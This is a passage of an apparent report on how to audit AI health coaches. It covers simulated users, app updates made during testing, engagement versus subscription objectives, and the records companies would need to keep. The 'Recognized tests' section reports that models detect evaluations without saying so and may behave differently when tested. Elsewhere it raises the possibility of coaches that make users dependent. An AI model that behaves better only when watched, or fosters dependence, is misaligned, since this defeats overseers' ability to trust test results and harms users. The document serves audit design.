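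Basing simulated users on health data can make them more realistic. In *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days*, Yun, Yang and colleagues (2025) built 68 simulated users from real people's sleep, demographic and personality data. Experts found them more realistic than simulated users based on demographics alone. After ten exchanges, a sleep coach identified the main problem assigned to them 89.7% of the time. This shows that the simulated users conveyed their problems, but the study didn't establish whether they would react to advice as people do.

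Yun and colleagues warn that when a language model plays a person, changing one thing about that person can lead the model to alter other traits, such as age or lifestyle, which would spoil a paired test. Wang and colleagues found in a pilot that simulated users steered conversations away from the original question, so they tested only first replies. An auditor can avoid both problems by writing the user's messages in advance, although a fixed script can't respond to what the coach says. Whether a coach gradually makes someone dependent still requires a study of real users.

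**Recognized tests.** *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test, or worse because nothing real is at stake. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in their internal activity. They don't always mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified test conversations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested was lower for Opus 4.6, at 2.3% compared with 11.0%.

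A company can compare how often its model mentions being tested during tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports this comparison for one model. Similar rates offer only limited reassurance, because the Opus figures show that a model can detect more tests while mentioning fewer. An auditor can make tests less obvious by using real users' messages, with their permission, and spreading them over ordinary days. If a coach behaves well whenever it detects a test, the gap between paired versions will shrink, so finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding a large one.

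A health coach can change while an auditor is testing it. About a week after the Google Health app launched in May 2026, Android Authority's *Google reveals massive list of fixes and new features* (2026) listed changes due in the coming weeks and months, some of them to the coach. Version 5.02 arrived on June 18, according to Android Authority's *Google Health's latest update is all about naps, metrics, and more control* (2026), and Android Authority later reported that version 5.07 came soon after 5.06. A company can also change the coach's hidden instructions without updating the app. If an auditor runs the original version of a test in June and the altered version in July, an update could produce the whole difference in results. Alternating the two versions within the same hour prevents this, and repeating a small fixed set of conversations every week shows when the coach has changed.

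A coach that optimizes app use is especially hard to distinguish from one that optimizes subscriptions, because people who open an app often may also be more likely to renew. An auditor can look for situations where the two objectives would lead to different replies, for example by comparing a user who has already paid for a year with one whose trial ends tomorrow. If both objectives still predict the same replies, the auditor can conclude only that either could be right.

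### Records the company would have to keep

To let an auditor make these checks, a company would need to keep:

- for every decision, the time, the coach's version, the data it had, the options available, what it chose and the probability of each option;
- the rules that determined when a user could receive a message;
- dated copies of the reward code, hidden instructions and tools, and old versions that still run;
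- the guidelines for human and automated raters, and a record of which ratings the company used in training;
- every comparison of product versions, including abandoned ones, with the results for app use and health, who made the decision and why;
- health outcomes for randomly chosen groups with and without prompts, including people who quit;
- reports of injuries, eating disorders and other harm, with the conversations that came before them;
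- results by subgroup.

Regulators could demand some of these records in an investigation, but they can't obtain records that nobody kept. Storing the probabilities takes few resources, and estimating them later is error-prone, as the 2025 pilot shows.

Keeping private health conversations for years creates a risk of leaks. A company could reduce the risk by removing names, limiting how long it keeps full conversations, and letting auditors run their analysis on the company's computers and take away only the totals. Auditors would still need to read some full conversations, with users' consent, to check that the recorded categories match what the coach wrote.
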